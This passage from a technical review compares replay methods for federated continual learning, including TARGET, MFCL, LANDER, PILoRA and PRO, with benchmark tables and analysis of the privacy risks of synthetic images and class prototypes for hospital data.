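| Method | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 16.5 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| TARGET | 34.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 11.3 |
| MFCL | 41.2 | 29.0 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| DDDR | 48.5 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 16.7 |

TARGET and MFCL make their images from the shared classifier alone, without a pretrained generator. DDDR's advantage over them comes partly from the 400 million web images used to pretrain its generator. Those images must have included many pictures of buses, chairs and houses, although Liang and colleagues point out that they did not include the two test datasets. In the five-task CIFAR-100 test, DDDR's accuracy fell to 17.6% without generated images of old classes and to 44.3% without generated images of current ones.

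The embeddings for all of CIFAR-100 contain at most 128,000 numbers, compared with 1.5 billion in the diffusion model. For each task, a client takes about 5 minutes to find the embeddings and 34 minutes to train the classifier. Generating 200 images of one class takes 3.6 minutes on a single graphics card, or about 73 minutes for the 20 classes in a task. The server can generate the images once and store them.

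Averaging may work badly when a class looks different from place to place. *GFedCL* criticises existing replay methods for ignoring such differences. It gives the example of hospitals in Florida seeing the Delta variant of COVID-19 while hospitals in New York see Omicron. A single average embedding for "COVID-19" might represent neither variant well. *CAN* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that earlier improvements to generative replay did not address the specifics of federated learning.

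*Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) generates images separately for each client. The server combines a description of the client's visual style with a text prompt for each class. The method is designed to train a model once, not over a sequence of tasks, and it works only if the generator can interpret the prompts. It could not reliably generate images of a new virus from the virus's name if that name was missing from the generator's training data.

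### Storing encoded exemplars

The Hybrid Replay method of Khademi Nori and colleagues stores compressed examples and generates only what a client lacks. It uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder $f$ turns an image into a short vector and a decoder $g$ turns the vector back into an approximate image. The vector for a CIFAR-100 image takes about 300 bytes, a tenth of the original's size, so a client can keep 200 encoded exemplars in the space of 20 original images.

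The model also uses these vectors to classify images, giving each image the label of the nearest class centre, much as iCaRL does. The server spaces the centres using the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula from physics in which particles repel each other at short range and attract each other further away. Training then pulls each image's vector towards its class centre.

For an old class that a client has seen, it decodes its stored vectors. For one it has not seen, it adds random noise to the class centre and decodes the result, so a clinic without tuberculosis patients can still train on synthetic tuberculosis scans. Khademi Nori and colleagues tested this in ten tasks, with 50 clients on CIFAR-100 and 300 on Tiny ImageNet:

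| Version | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.8 | 57.9 |
| A tenth of the memory | 60.4 | 54.0 |
| No stored exemplars | 52.3 | 49.0 |
| No synthetic images of unseen classes | 51.8 | 47.0 |
| Real exemplars instead of encoded ones | 66.5 | 59.3 |

GLFC, with 20 real exemplars per class, reached 61.8% and 54.2%. Compression lowered scores by only 0.7 and 1.4 points, which supports Khademi Nori and colleagues' view that replay doesn't need high-quality images. Removing either source of old images lowered scores far more, so in these tests neither source could make up for the loss of the other.

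Hybrid Replay also makes copies of copies. Whenever the encoder changes, the client decodes its old vectors with the old decoder and encodes the results with the new encoder. By the tenth task, an exemplar from the first task has been decoded and re-encoded nine times.

Khademi Nori and colleagues rank the method's privacy above that of real exemplars and below that of generators. But each vector comes from one patient's scan, and everyone in the federation has the decoder, so someone who steals the vectors can decode them into approximate scans. For a new class, each client also sends the server the average of its vectors, and if that average comes from a single patient, the server can try to decode it.

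### Does synthetic mean private?

A generator can memorise its training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They took the captions of the 350,000 most frequently duplicated images in its training data, generated 500 images for each, and looked for captions that repeatedly produced almost the same picture. They found 109 near-copies of training images, which is a small share of a set chosen for its heavy duplication.

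Smaller generators can memorise much more of their training data. The same researchers trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and recovered 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. A hospital's generator would resemble these models more than Stable Diffusion, because it would train repeatedly on a small dataset. In some of Mei and colleagues' experiments, the client's diffusion model made 1,000 passes over the data in each stage. Keeping that model on the client protects it from the server, but if it has memorised scans, the client still stores them after deleting the originals.

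*Handling Data Heterogeneity with Generative Replay in Collaborative Learning for Medical Imaging* (2021) warned that replayed images may reveal patients' private information. As an alternative, it proposed that each institution compress its records with a shared encoder and upload the vectors with their labels. The server then generates no scans, but it holds a vector for every patient, and these vectors can also be personal data.

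DDDR's frozen generator can't memorise the clients' images, because its weights never change. Whatever it reveals about them must come through the embeddings or the classifier. Liang and colleagues ran three checks on the embeddings:

- Gradient inversion failed to recover training images from the gradients of the embeddings.
- In five randomly chosen classes, even the most similar pairs of real and generated images differed noticeably.
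- Adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 to the embeddings hardly changed accuracy or the images.

The DDDR paper interprets the last result as showing that the method can add privacy with little drawback. But if the noise leaves the images unchanged, it has not hidden whatever they show about the clients' data. The paper also does not calculate ε. All three checks used classes with hundreds of images, but the technique that DDDR adapts was designed to make a diffusion model depict one particular object from a few photographs. If the clients had only one case of a disease, the embedding would be fitted to one patient's scan.

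### What noise costs

Farquhar and Gal make their generators differentially private by limiting the size of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise before updating the discriminator. The generator receives information about the real data only through the discriminator, so the privacy guarantee also covers the generator.

The experiments used MNIST, split into five pairs of digits, with the classifier choosing among all the digits. One version treated 1% of the data as public and used it to pretrain the generators and set the limits on the gradients. With ε = 1 or 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸ for each class, the private generators gave better accuracy than replaying the public data alone, and looser privacy limits gave better results.

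Without public data, accuracy was much lower than with ordinary generators, even with a privacy budget of ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁴, which Farquhar and Gal call excessively generous. A procedure that published each image in full with probability 10⁻⁴ would satisfy that δ, but because MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, it would publish 0.6 images per digit on average.

Even for handwritten digits, the private generators needed some public examples to work well. Hospitals might find public pneumonia scans or patients who agree to share theirs, but no such scans would exist at first for a new virus. DDDR might need less noise because a client trains about a thousand numbers per class instead of a whole generator. However, Liang and colleagues did not test it with a formal privacy guarantee.

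### Medical scans and other specialised data

A frozen generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned, and the web images it was trained on include few CT scans. Liang and colleagues tested DDDR on two collections of medical scans, including one of liver tumours, and the generated images looked similar to the real ones. However, they did not train a classifier on the generated images. A generated scan can look realistic but lack the small lesion that distinguishes one disease from another, so this similarity doesn't show that DDDR would work for diagnosis.

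Adapting the generator could help. *LoRA-Loop* (2025) adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen Stable Diffusion for each task, then selects generated images according to the model's confidence in them. It outperformed earlier synthetic replay methods for models that combine images and text, though the tests were not federated. The extra weights let the generator produce images it could not make before, but they could also memorise patients' scans. Liang and colleagues give this risk as a reason for keeping the generator's weights fixed.

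Different types of data need different generators. *When Generator Replay Degrades* argues that this limits a federation's replay to one type of data, and it replaces generated inputs with feature statistics that work for images, text and graphs. In *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), clients fine-tune a model that handles both images and text, and replay synthetic embeddings instead of complete synthetic images and sentences.

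## Images synthesised from the shared model

In data-free synthesis, the server trains a generator using only the global model, whereas the generators described so far learned from clients' images or a huge public collection. The generator turns random numbers into images, the global model classifies them, and training adjusts only the generator's weights until the model confidently assigns each image to the intended class. Clients can then replay the images in later tasks, including images of diseases they have never seen, without storing or uploading old scans.

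### The loss terms

Let $F$ be the global model after the latest task, $\hat x = G(z)$ an image generated from noise $z$, and $\hat y$ a randomly chosen old class. The basic term is the classification loss, $\mathrm{CE}(F(\hat x), \hat y)$, which is needed to link each image to a class. It isn't enough by itself, because a network can confidently classify images that look nothing like its training data.

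The classification loss also favours easy images. A generator could keep producing textbook pneumonia, far from the boundary with tuberculosis, and a model that trained on those images would not learn where the boundary lies. TARGET, the method of Zhang and colleagues, therefore trains a student network $S$ to imitate the global model on the synthetic images, and gives the generator the extra loss

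$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = -\,\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(\hat x), S(\hat x)\big),$$

where ω is 1 if the two networks choose different classes and 0 if they agree. The generator lowers this loss by finding images that the student still gets wrong. The student then trains on those images, and the generator has to find others.

*A Data-Free Approach to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting in Federated Class Incremental Learning* (Babakniya, Fabian and colleagues, 2023) presents MFCL, a method that has no student but adds a term for class diversity. The term averages the model's predicted probabilities over a batch of images and rewards high entropy in that average. With two diseases, a batch that the model classifies entirely as pneumonia has an average of (1, 0) and an entropy of 0, while an even split has an average of (0.5, 0.5) and an entropy of 0.69. The term stops the generator from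 neglecting some classes but still allows the model to be certain about each image.

Both methods also use the network's batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale features during training and keep running averages of each feature's mean and variance, so the model comes with a summary of how real images behave inside it. The generator tries to reproduce that summary. In TARGET the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BN}} = \sum_l \Big( \|\mu_l(\hat x) - \mu_l\| + \|\sigma_l^2(\hat x) - \sigma_l^2\| \Big),$$

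where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the stored values for layer $l$, and $\mu_l(\hat x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat x)$ are the values for a batch of synthetic images. This term discourages images that get the right label but have features unlike those of real images.

MFCL's last term, $\|\hat x - \mathrm{blur}(\hat x)\|^2$, penalises the difference between an image and a blurred copy of it. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so this term suppresses pixel noise.

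Babakniya and colleagues removed three of the terms one at a time, using CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. The entries are accuracies in per cent:

| Term removed | Average incremental accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 33.3 |
| Smoothness | 43.9 | 32.4 |
| Batch statistics | 38.5 | 24.4 |
| Class diversity | 38.4 | 22.3 |

Smoothness contributed little. A hospital might do better without it, since blurring can remove the small details that distinguish one disease from another.

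### TARGET sends the images

At the end of each task, TARGET's server trains the generator and the student in turn and saves the images. It then discards both networks and sends the images to the clients. During the next task, each client minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta_k(x), y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\theta_{k-1}(\hat x), \theta_k(\hat x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a real new image and $\hat x$ a synthetic old one. This is almost the loss from Zhang and colleagues' forgetting experiment with distillation. There, the new model had to agree with the old one on images of new classes. Here, it has to agree on imitations of the old classes.

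The change helped modestly. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-100 in per cent:

| Data split | Distillation on new images, 5 tasks | TARGET, 5 tasks | Distillation on new images, 10 tasks | TARGET, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 30.6 | 36.3 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| β = 1 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| β = 0.5 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 20.7 |

The factor α sets the balance between accuracy on old classes and accuracy on new ones. With CIFAR-100 split into two tasks of 50 classes, accuracy at α = 3 was 28.3% on the old classes and 62.5% on the new ones. At α = 25, the figures were 66.0% and 29.3%. The best average, 51.9%, came at α = 15.

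Synthetic images were less effective than real ones. A buffer of 2,000 synthetic images did about as well as 1,000 real exemplars in a federated version of iCaRL, and TARGET could not match iCaRL when both used the same number of images. A server can generate any number of images, but accuracy hardly improved beyond 8,000.

### MFCL sends the generator

In MFCL, the server sends each client the generator, which the client uses to make its own images. The generator stays the same size however many classes it covers. A client that pauses participation can delete the generator and download it again later, but it cannot recover a deleted exemplar.

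Treating MFCL's synthetic images like real ones in ordinary training raised average incremental accuracy only from 22.3% with plain federated averaging to 25.7%. The gain was small because every image of an old class is synthetic and every image of a new class is real. A network can therefore separate pneumonia from the new virus by whether the scan looks synthetic, and it will then misclassify a real pneumonia scan as the virus.

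MFCL's clients therefore use a loss with three parts:

- On new images, the classification loss compares only the scores of the new classes. Training on the virus then no longer pushes down the score for tuberculosis.
- On the mixture of real and synthetic images, the client trains only the last layer and freezes the features, so the features can't adapt to the difference in style.
- A distillation term keeps the features close to those of the previous global model, especially the features that mattered most to the old last layer.

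In an experiment with 50 clients, five of them in each round, the method with all three parts reached an average incremental accuracy of 45.0%, compared with 26.8% for FedCIL and 67.1% for a version that kept all the old data. Removing the first part lowered final accuracy from 33.3% to 11.3%, a bigger drop than removing any of the generator's terms caused in the earlier table.

MFCL's 45.0% is an average over all stages, so it is not comparable with TARGET's final accuracies. *When Generator Replay Degrades* reran both methods under the same conditions on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and found similar accuracies. With a small replay budget, TARGET reached 35.9% and MFCL 37.8%. With a larger budget, TARGET reached 43.2% and MFCL 44.0%.

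Both methods also make copies of copies, because the server synthesises old classes from a model that learned them partly from earlier synthetic images.

### LANDER anchors classes to their names

The global model may confidently assign a wide range of images to a class, including many that would teach a new model nothing useful. Tran, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Enhanced Data-free Approach for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, narrow the search by fixing in advance where each class should lie in feature space. Their method, LANDER, feeds a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" to a pretrained language model and uses the resulting embedding $e_y$ as the anchor for class $y$. While clients train on real images, they add the loss

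$$B(x) = \max\big(0,\; \|e_y - W f(x)\|^2 - r\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector and $W$ a learned matrix that converts it to the length of the embedding. The server later applies the same loss to the synthetic images, so the generator looks for each class where the clients put it. The generator also takes the anchor as its input. The randomness comes from an extra layer that the server keeps resetting.

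The radius $r$ allows for natural differences between images. Without it, a client with only a few images of a class could move them all onto the anchor. The best value of $r$ was about half the smallest distance between two anchors.

LANDER was much more accurate than TARGET on CIFAR-100. With five clients, the final accuracies were:

| Data split | TARGET, 5 tasks | LANDER, 5 tasks | TARGET, 10 tasks | LANDER, 10 tasks |
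|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 36.3 | 52.6 | 24.8 | 40.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 33.3 | 48.2 | 20.7 | 33.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 28.3 | 43.4 | 19.3 | 29.3 |

On Tiny ImageNet the gain was only about four points. The evidence that LANDER forgets less than TARGET is also weaker than it looks. At β = 0.5, Tran and colleagues report forgetting of 39 points for TARGET and 31 for LANDER. They attribute TARGET's figures to the original TARGET paper, but that paper reports 27 points, which is lower than LANDER's figure.

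The meaning of the names contributes little. When Tran and colleagues replaced each name with a number, as in "a photo of a 17", accuracy fell only from 52.6% to 50.1% in the IID test with five tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sharing fixed anchors. This is useful for hospitals, because a language model's training data may not include the name of a new virus.

The number of clients matters more. When Tran and colleagues divided the same data among 50 clients instead of five, LANDER's accuracy fell to 28.4% and TARGET's to 12.8%. Babakniya and colleagues had already argued that CIFAR-100 is too small for such tests, because with 100 clients and ten tasks, each client would get about five images per class. They regrouped ImageNet into broader classes with up to 7,500 images each and ran MFCL with 300 clients.

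### CAN asks the clients for guidance

In TARGET, MFCL and LANDER, the server decides what to synthesise, and all clients receive the same images or the same generator. Rong and colleagues object that clients know their own data better than the server does and forget different things. A hospital that still sees tuberculosis every week needs few synthetic tuberculosis scans, while one in the middle of a virus outbreak may need many.

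Rong and colleagues report that their method, CAN (clients as navigators), achieves better accuracy than earlier methods while using a smaller buffer. Clients help generate the images and choose which ones to replay based on what they are likely to forget. This guidance could itself be sensitive, though, because a server that learns which diseases a hospital's model recognises best, or is forgetting, learns something about the hospital's patients.

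### Is there a new privacy risk?

Babakniya and colleagues write that training the generator introduces no new privacy issues, because the server uses no additional information. Tran and colleagues say much the same of LANDER.

The claim is nearly correct for the server. The generator depends only on the global model and random numbers, so the server could already have extracted from the model anything that the images show. The same is true of any client that received the model. If the clients trained the model with differential privacy, that guarantee also covers the images by the post-processing property. One small exception is that, according to Tran and colleagues, TARGET and MFCL also need the mean and standard deviation of the real training images. LANDER learns substitutes for these values without losing accuracy.

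The server may still be able to extract a lot from the shared model. Model inversion attacks also work by searching for images that a model confidently assigns to a class, and they are most revealing when the class has few members. In a face-recognition model, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class is a picture of that person. If a disease has only one patient, that patient is similarly exposed. With data-free synthesis, the server runs the same kind of search after every task and distributes the results, even if nobody has decided to attack the model. If one of TARGET's images did reproduce a patient's scan, every client would have a copy, and erasing it would be as hard as erasing a shared exemplar.

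Synthesising images from the shared model is compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the combined model. This is an advantage over FedCIL, whose server collects each client's generator. Secure aggregation hides which hospital contributed what, but it doesn't change the global model or the images synthesised from it.

The evidence that the synthetic images don't resemble real ones is mostly visual. Babakniya and colleagues show a sample of them beside real images and conclude that the synthetic images preserve privacy because they don't look like any particular training image. Zhang and colleagues and Tran and colleagues offer similar comparisons. A small sample from classes with hundreds of images each is weak evidence about a class with only one image. Appearance is also a poor guide to the information an image contains. *Privacy-Preserving Student Learning with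 Differentially Private Data-Free Distillation* (2024) notes that people could not recognise its synthetic digits as handwriting, yet a model trained on them was accurate.

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, measured the leak directly. (This is the Zhang who led the work on TARGET.) They trained a teacher on CIFAR-10, synthesised images from it, and trained a student on those images and the teacher's outputs. They then ran a membership inference attack on the student, using 500 deliberately mislabelled images to stand in for the most exposed records. The attacker could wrongly say "present" for only 0.1% of absent records:

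| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Present records detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 100 |
| Data-free distillation | 92.1 | 43.4 |
| Differential privacy, less noise | 90.4 | 9.3 |
| Differential privacy, more noise | 83.3 | 0.4 |

The student trained on no real images, but the attack still detected 43% of the records. In one example, a synthetic image had a visual similarity of only 0.17 to a real one, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the scores the two images produced had a correlation of nearly 0.999. Zhao and Zhang conclude that such an image can draw out what the teacher has memorised about a record, which the student then copies.

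Distillation on synthetic images can pass traces of a record on to the next model, which weakens the claim about new risks. A hospital that joins in year 8 might detect a patient from year 1 whose traces would otherwise have faded. Zhao and Zhang tested only one round of distillation, outside federated learning and on the worst cases, so their result doesn't show how long the traces would last.

### When the model learned a class badly

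*When Generator Replay Degrades* tests its claim that replaying poor synthetic images of a badly learned class harms later tasks. Its authors divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, gave clients different classes and task orders, and deliberately weakened task 4. Fewer clients had data for it, or they had fewer examples or less training time. Nothing else changed. They then compared replayed samples of a task 4 class with real test images of that class, using a distance between two sets of features that is near zero when the sets have the same distribution. They also measured how much accuracy on the later tasks fell compared with a run in which task 4 was normal:

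| Method | What it replays | Accuracy on task 4 after learning it (%) | Distance from real images | Loss on later tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET | Synthetic images | 36.5 | 0.19 | 13.4 |
| MFCL | Synthetic images | 37.9 | 0.17 | 11.9 |
| Hybrid Replay | Encoded exemplars and synthetic images | 41.3 | 0.15 | 9.7 |
| FedCBDR | Real exemplars | 47.4 | 0.12 | 6.4 |
| PRO | Class statistics in feature space | 52.8 | 0.08 | 3.2 |

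PRO is the paper's own method. For each method, the runs with a greater distance also tended to have larger losses on later tasks.

The results fit the paper's claim but don't establish it. A model that learned task 4 badly may also start task 5 with worse features, so weakening task 4 more severely could increase both the distance and the later losses without one causing the other. FedCBDR lost 6.4 points although it replays real images, so synthetic images can't be the only cause of the losses. A more direct test would keep the weakened model and replace only its synthetic images with real ones.

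The final accuracies reported for this test are identical to those of the paper's main experiment, although a loss of 13.4 points on six of ten tasks should lower the overall average by about eight points. The reported figures probably come from runs with a normal task 4.

Another experiment in the paper gives stronger evidence that these methods depend on good initial learning. It varied the share of clients that had data for each task. As the share fell from 80% to 20%, TARGET's final accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 24.7%, MFCL's from 41.1% to 26.0%, and FedCBDR's from 43.8% to 34.4%.

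A federation could wait for more cases of a new virus before synthesising any scans. But hospitals would then have to keep their early scans for longer, which might break their promises to delete them.

### Normalisation layers and other kinds of data

The batch statistics are the generator's only direct information about real images, and not every network stores them. Babakniya and colleagues suggest group normalisation as a substitute, but that method normalises each image separately and keeps no running averages. They also point out that clients can compute the statistics of chosen layers and send them to the server. This would reveal more about the clients' data, though secure aggregation could limit what the server sees to totals. A system that relies on differential privacy has to protect these statistics as well as the weights.

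Non-IID data can make the statistics misleading. Suppose a feature averages 0 at one hospital and 4 at another, with a variance of 1 at each. If the server averages the stored values as it does the weights, it gets a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, although the true variance across both hospitals is 5. A generator that matched the averaged values would produce scans with this feature around 2, a value that is uncommon at both hospitals.

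The method also depends on the data being images. A generator learns by making small changes to pixels, and text has no equivalent because a vocabulary has no intermediate values between words. The smoothness term makes no sense for text either. In its text and graph experiments, *When Generator Replay Degrades* compares PRO with methods designed for those kinds of data instead of with TARGET and MFCL.

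## Class prototypes and feature statistics as memory

A federation can also retain information about a class without keeping any real or synthetic images. It stores a prototype, the mean of the class's feature vectors, and deletes the images used to compute it.

To replay the class later, the system draws pseudo-features around the prototype:

$$\tilde u = \mu + \gamma\,\sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

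Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each feature, γ scales the spread, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If tuberculosis scans have a mean of (2, 5) and deviations of (0.4, 0.2), a draw of ε = (1, −1) with γ = 1 gives (2.4, 4.8). The network trains on this vector, labelled tuberculosis, alongside the features of real new scans. The vector enters the network after the encoder, which turns inputs into features, so only the later layers learn from it and the encoder gets no more examples of the old class.

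PASS, a 2021 method for training on one machine, keeps one mean per old class and adds random noise to it. In FedProto (2022), a federated method, clients send their class means, or prototypes, to the server, and each client trains its features to stay near the global means. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PILoRA*, point out that forgetting and differences between clients both call for features that are close together within a class and far apart between classes. FedProto has no replay and forgets heavily. *When Generator Replay Degrades* reports that its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks is 20.7%, compared with 10.8% for plain averaging.

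### Drift, and the price of a frozen encoder

The main weakness of prototypes is drift. Suppose the encoder places tuberculosis scans around (2, 0). Training on the new virus then changes the encoder, so tuberculosis scans land around (3, 1) and virus scans around (2, 0). The stored prototype is still (2, 0), and replaying it teaches the classifier to call virus scans tuberculosis. iCaRL avoids this by recomputing its class means from stored images.

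Freezing the encoder removes drift, but the classifier can then separate only classes whose features already differ. If a frozen encoder gives virus and pneumonia scans the same features, the classifier cannot learn to tell them apart.

Yoo and Park (2026), in *Federated Class Incremental Learning: A Pseudo Feature Based Approach Without Exemplars*, freeze the encoder after the first task. Clients and the server then exchange only the last layer and the prototypes. Because the method doesn't store the spread of an old class's features, it borrows the spread of a new class's features. A client finds the new class whose prototype is most similar to the old one, then shifts that class's real features by the difference between the two prototypes. If the old tuberculosis prototype is (1, 5) and the new virus prototype is (5, 2), the shift is (−4, 3), and a virus scan with features (6, 2) becomes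 a pseudo-feature for tuberculosis at (2, 5).

The client also projects the shift onto the main directions in which the prototypes differ. If it keeps all those directions, the projection changes nothing, because the shift is a difference between two prototypes. The client needs real scans of the nearest new class, which a hospital that sees few diseases may not have.

Yoo and Park compared their method with MFCL, which synthesises images. The entries are average accuracy and average forgetting in per cent:

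| Dataset and steps | Accuracy, pseudo-features | Accuracy, MFCL | Forgetting, pseudo-features | Forgetting, MFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 5 steps of 10 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40 classes, then 20 steps of 3 | 49.3 | 37.1 | 10.9 | 43.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes, then 5 steps of 20 | 37.6 | 27.7 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes, then 20 steps of 5 | 37.0 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 48.2 |

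The paper's body text reports lower forgetting on CIFAR-100, but those numbers are for Tiny ImageNet. The abstract and the results table both give 9.6% for the first row.

A longer sequence of steps lowers MFCL's performance but hardly affects the frozen encoder's. However, the tests favored the encoder by including 40% or 50% of all classes in the first task. A federation that began with only pneumonia and tuberculosis would freeze an encoder that had learned to separate just two diseases.

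### PILoRA starts from a pretrained encoder

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem with an encoder pretrained without labels on a large image collection. They freeze its weights and train small additions to them, a technique called LoRA. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, which has about 590,000 numbers, the addition is the product of two thin matrices with 6,144 numbers in total. A penalty pushes each task's additions in a different direction from earlier ones.

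The classifier has one trainable prototype $m_c$ per class. The probability of class $c$ is proportional to $\exp(-\delta\|f(x) - m_c\|^2)$, where $f(x)$ is the feature vector and $\delta$ is a constant, so the predicted class is the one with the nearest prototype. Each client uploads its prototypes and the mean features of the classes it holds. The server gives more weight to prototypes that lie close to the clients' mean features, so a hospital without tuberculosis patients has less influence on the tuberculosis prototype.

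On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks with each client holding six of each task's ten classes, this weighting raised final accuracy from 26.8% to 69.5%. The printed formula can't explain such a large difference. It makes the weights proportional to $\exp(0.2\,a)$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, so no client can have more than 1.22 times the weight of another. Dividing $a$ by 0.2 instead would allow a ratio of 148, which fits the result better.

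In the same tests, accuracy depended heavily on keeping the encoder frozen. Training only the prototypes reached 68.6%, so the LoRA additions contributed less than a percentage point. Fine-tuning the whole encoder reached 11.3%. Freezing the encoder did little harm to accuracy in this case because the pretrained features already suited everyday photographs.

Pretraining also helped the rival methods. TARGET scored 20.7% in its original ten-task test at β = 0.5. With Guo and colleagues' pretrained encoder and ten clients, it scored 66.1%, compared with 68.5% for PILoRA. On Tiny ImageNet at β = 0.05, PILoRA scored 73.6% and TARGET 69.3%. The choice of encoder therefore mattered more than that of memory. Hospitals would need an encoder that suits medical scans, and these results can't show how well a pretrained one would separate a new disease.

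### How PRO replays class statistics

PRO, the method that *When Generator Replay Degrades* introduces, lets the encoder change a little and requires no outside pretraining. It divides the network into an encoder, a small adapter and a classifier. For each class, the server holds the mean and standard deviation of the encoder's features and the number of examples. In each round:

1. The server sends the model and the statistics of all old classes to the clients.
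2. Each client briefly trains on its new data, with a penalty for moving far from the global model. On CIFAR-100, the encoder can change only in the first two of a task's 20 rounds.
3. The client draws up to 20 pseudo-features per old class and mixes them with the features of new examples, so that all classes count about equally.
4. It trains the adapter and the classifier on this mixture and returns the updated model.
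5. The server averages the clients' models.

After the last round of a task, clients use the finished global model to compute the statistics of the new classes. If they used their own models, the server would average vectors from different feature spaces. Each client sends the mean of each feature and the mean of its square, which are enough to compute the overall variance. In the earlier example, a feature averaged 0 at one hospital and 4 at another, with a variance of 1 at each. The mean squares are 1 and 17, which average 9, and subtracting the square of the overall mean (2² = 4) gives an overall variance of 5.

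Pseudo-features enter before the adapter so that the adapter also learns from the old classes. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 43.3% to 38.6% when they entered after the adapter instead. Keeping outdated statistics instead of recomputing them under the global model gave 40.9%, and removing the old-class memory gave 24.2%.

PRO also depends on a warm-up, in which clients train the encoder on the unlabelled training split before the first task. Without the warm-up, its accuracy was 37.8%, slightly below the 39.0% of FedCBDR, which replays real exemplars. The split apparently includes images of classes that arrive only in later tasks. A hospital federation could not include a future virus in its warm-up, because no scans of it would exist yet. The paper states that every method received the same warm-up, but its table of running times lists a warm-up time only for PRO and PRO-MAX.

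### How PRO-MAX corrects for drift

PRO computes a class's statistics once and can't recompute them after the data are gone. PRO-MAX estimates how far each old mean should move by watching new examples near it. Each client records the features of 128 current examples before and after its brief training on new data. For an old class with mean μ, it takes the five examples whose earlier features $u_i^-$ were closest to μ and averages their movements:

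$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,(u_i^+ - u_i^-)}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u_i^- - \mu\|^2}{2\tau^2}\Big).$$

The constant τ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. If the only two neighbours have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and move by (1, 0) and (0, 1), the estimate is their weighted average movement, (0.75, 0.25), and a tuberculosis mean at (2, 0) moves to (2.75, 0.25). The server combines the clients' estimates, weighting each by $q = \sum_i \alpha_i$, so hospitals with examples closer to the old class count for more.

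The method assumes that old and new examples at the same place in feature space move together. The paper proves that the expected squared error of a client's estimate is at most

$$2\beta^2 r^2 + \frac{2\sigma_\delta^2}{q},$$

where $r$ is the distance to the farthest neighbour used, β measures how quickly movement changes from place to place, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the random variation in movement. If nothing in the new data resembles tuberculosis, $r$ is large and $q$ is small, so the bound allows a large error. The weighting between hospitals doesn't solve this, because it only compares them with one another. Unless the weights are almost zero, the server still applies a full correction when every hospital's examples are far away. The correction also moves only the mean and leaves the old standard deviation in place.

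In the experiments, PRO-MAX's stored means were closer in direction to means recomputed from held-out data than PRO's were. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.73 for PRO and 0.86 for PRO-MAX on CIFAR-100, 0.82 and 0.91 on a text dataset, and 0.68 and 0.79 on a graph dataset.

### Results on images, text and graphs

The main tests made the clients very different. Only 40% of them had data for any one task, those clients saw half of its classes, and the order of tasks varied from client to client. These are final accuracies in per cent:

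| Dataset | Plain averaging | Best rival | PRO | PRO-MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 7.9 | 39.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 3.7 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| THUCNews-10 (news articles) | 61.1 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 39.8 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Cora (citation graph) | 39.8 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv (citation graph) | 28.4 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 51.9 |

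FedCBDR was the strongest competing method on images, and methods made for text or graphs were the strongest competing methods on the other datasets. Only the encoder had to change between types of data.

PRO's advantage was smaller when all clients followed the same sequence of tasks. In that setting, PRO reached 43.9% on CIFAR-100 and PRO-MAX reached 46.7%. FedCBDR, which replayed five examples for every pseudo-feature in PRO, reached 45.8%. The statistics seem to help most when clients follow different task sequences, which fits the paper's earlier test with a deliberately weakened task.

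A mean alone gives most of the benefit. PRO-MAX reached 43.5% with no spread, 46.1% with a tenth of the measured deviation, and 42.7% with four tenths. More spread may hurt because the system varies each feature independently, which produces combinations that real examples don't have.

### What a prototype discloses

When a class has only one record, its mean is that record's feature vector. In PRO, the server sends every client the class's mean, count and standard deviation. If the federation has seen only one case of a disease, every client receives that patient's exact feature vector, along with a count of 1 and a standard deviation of practically zero.

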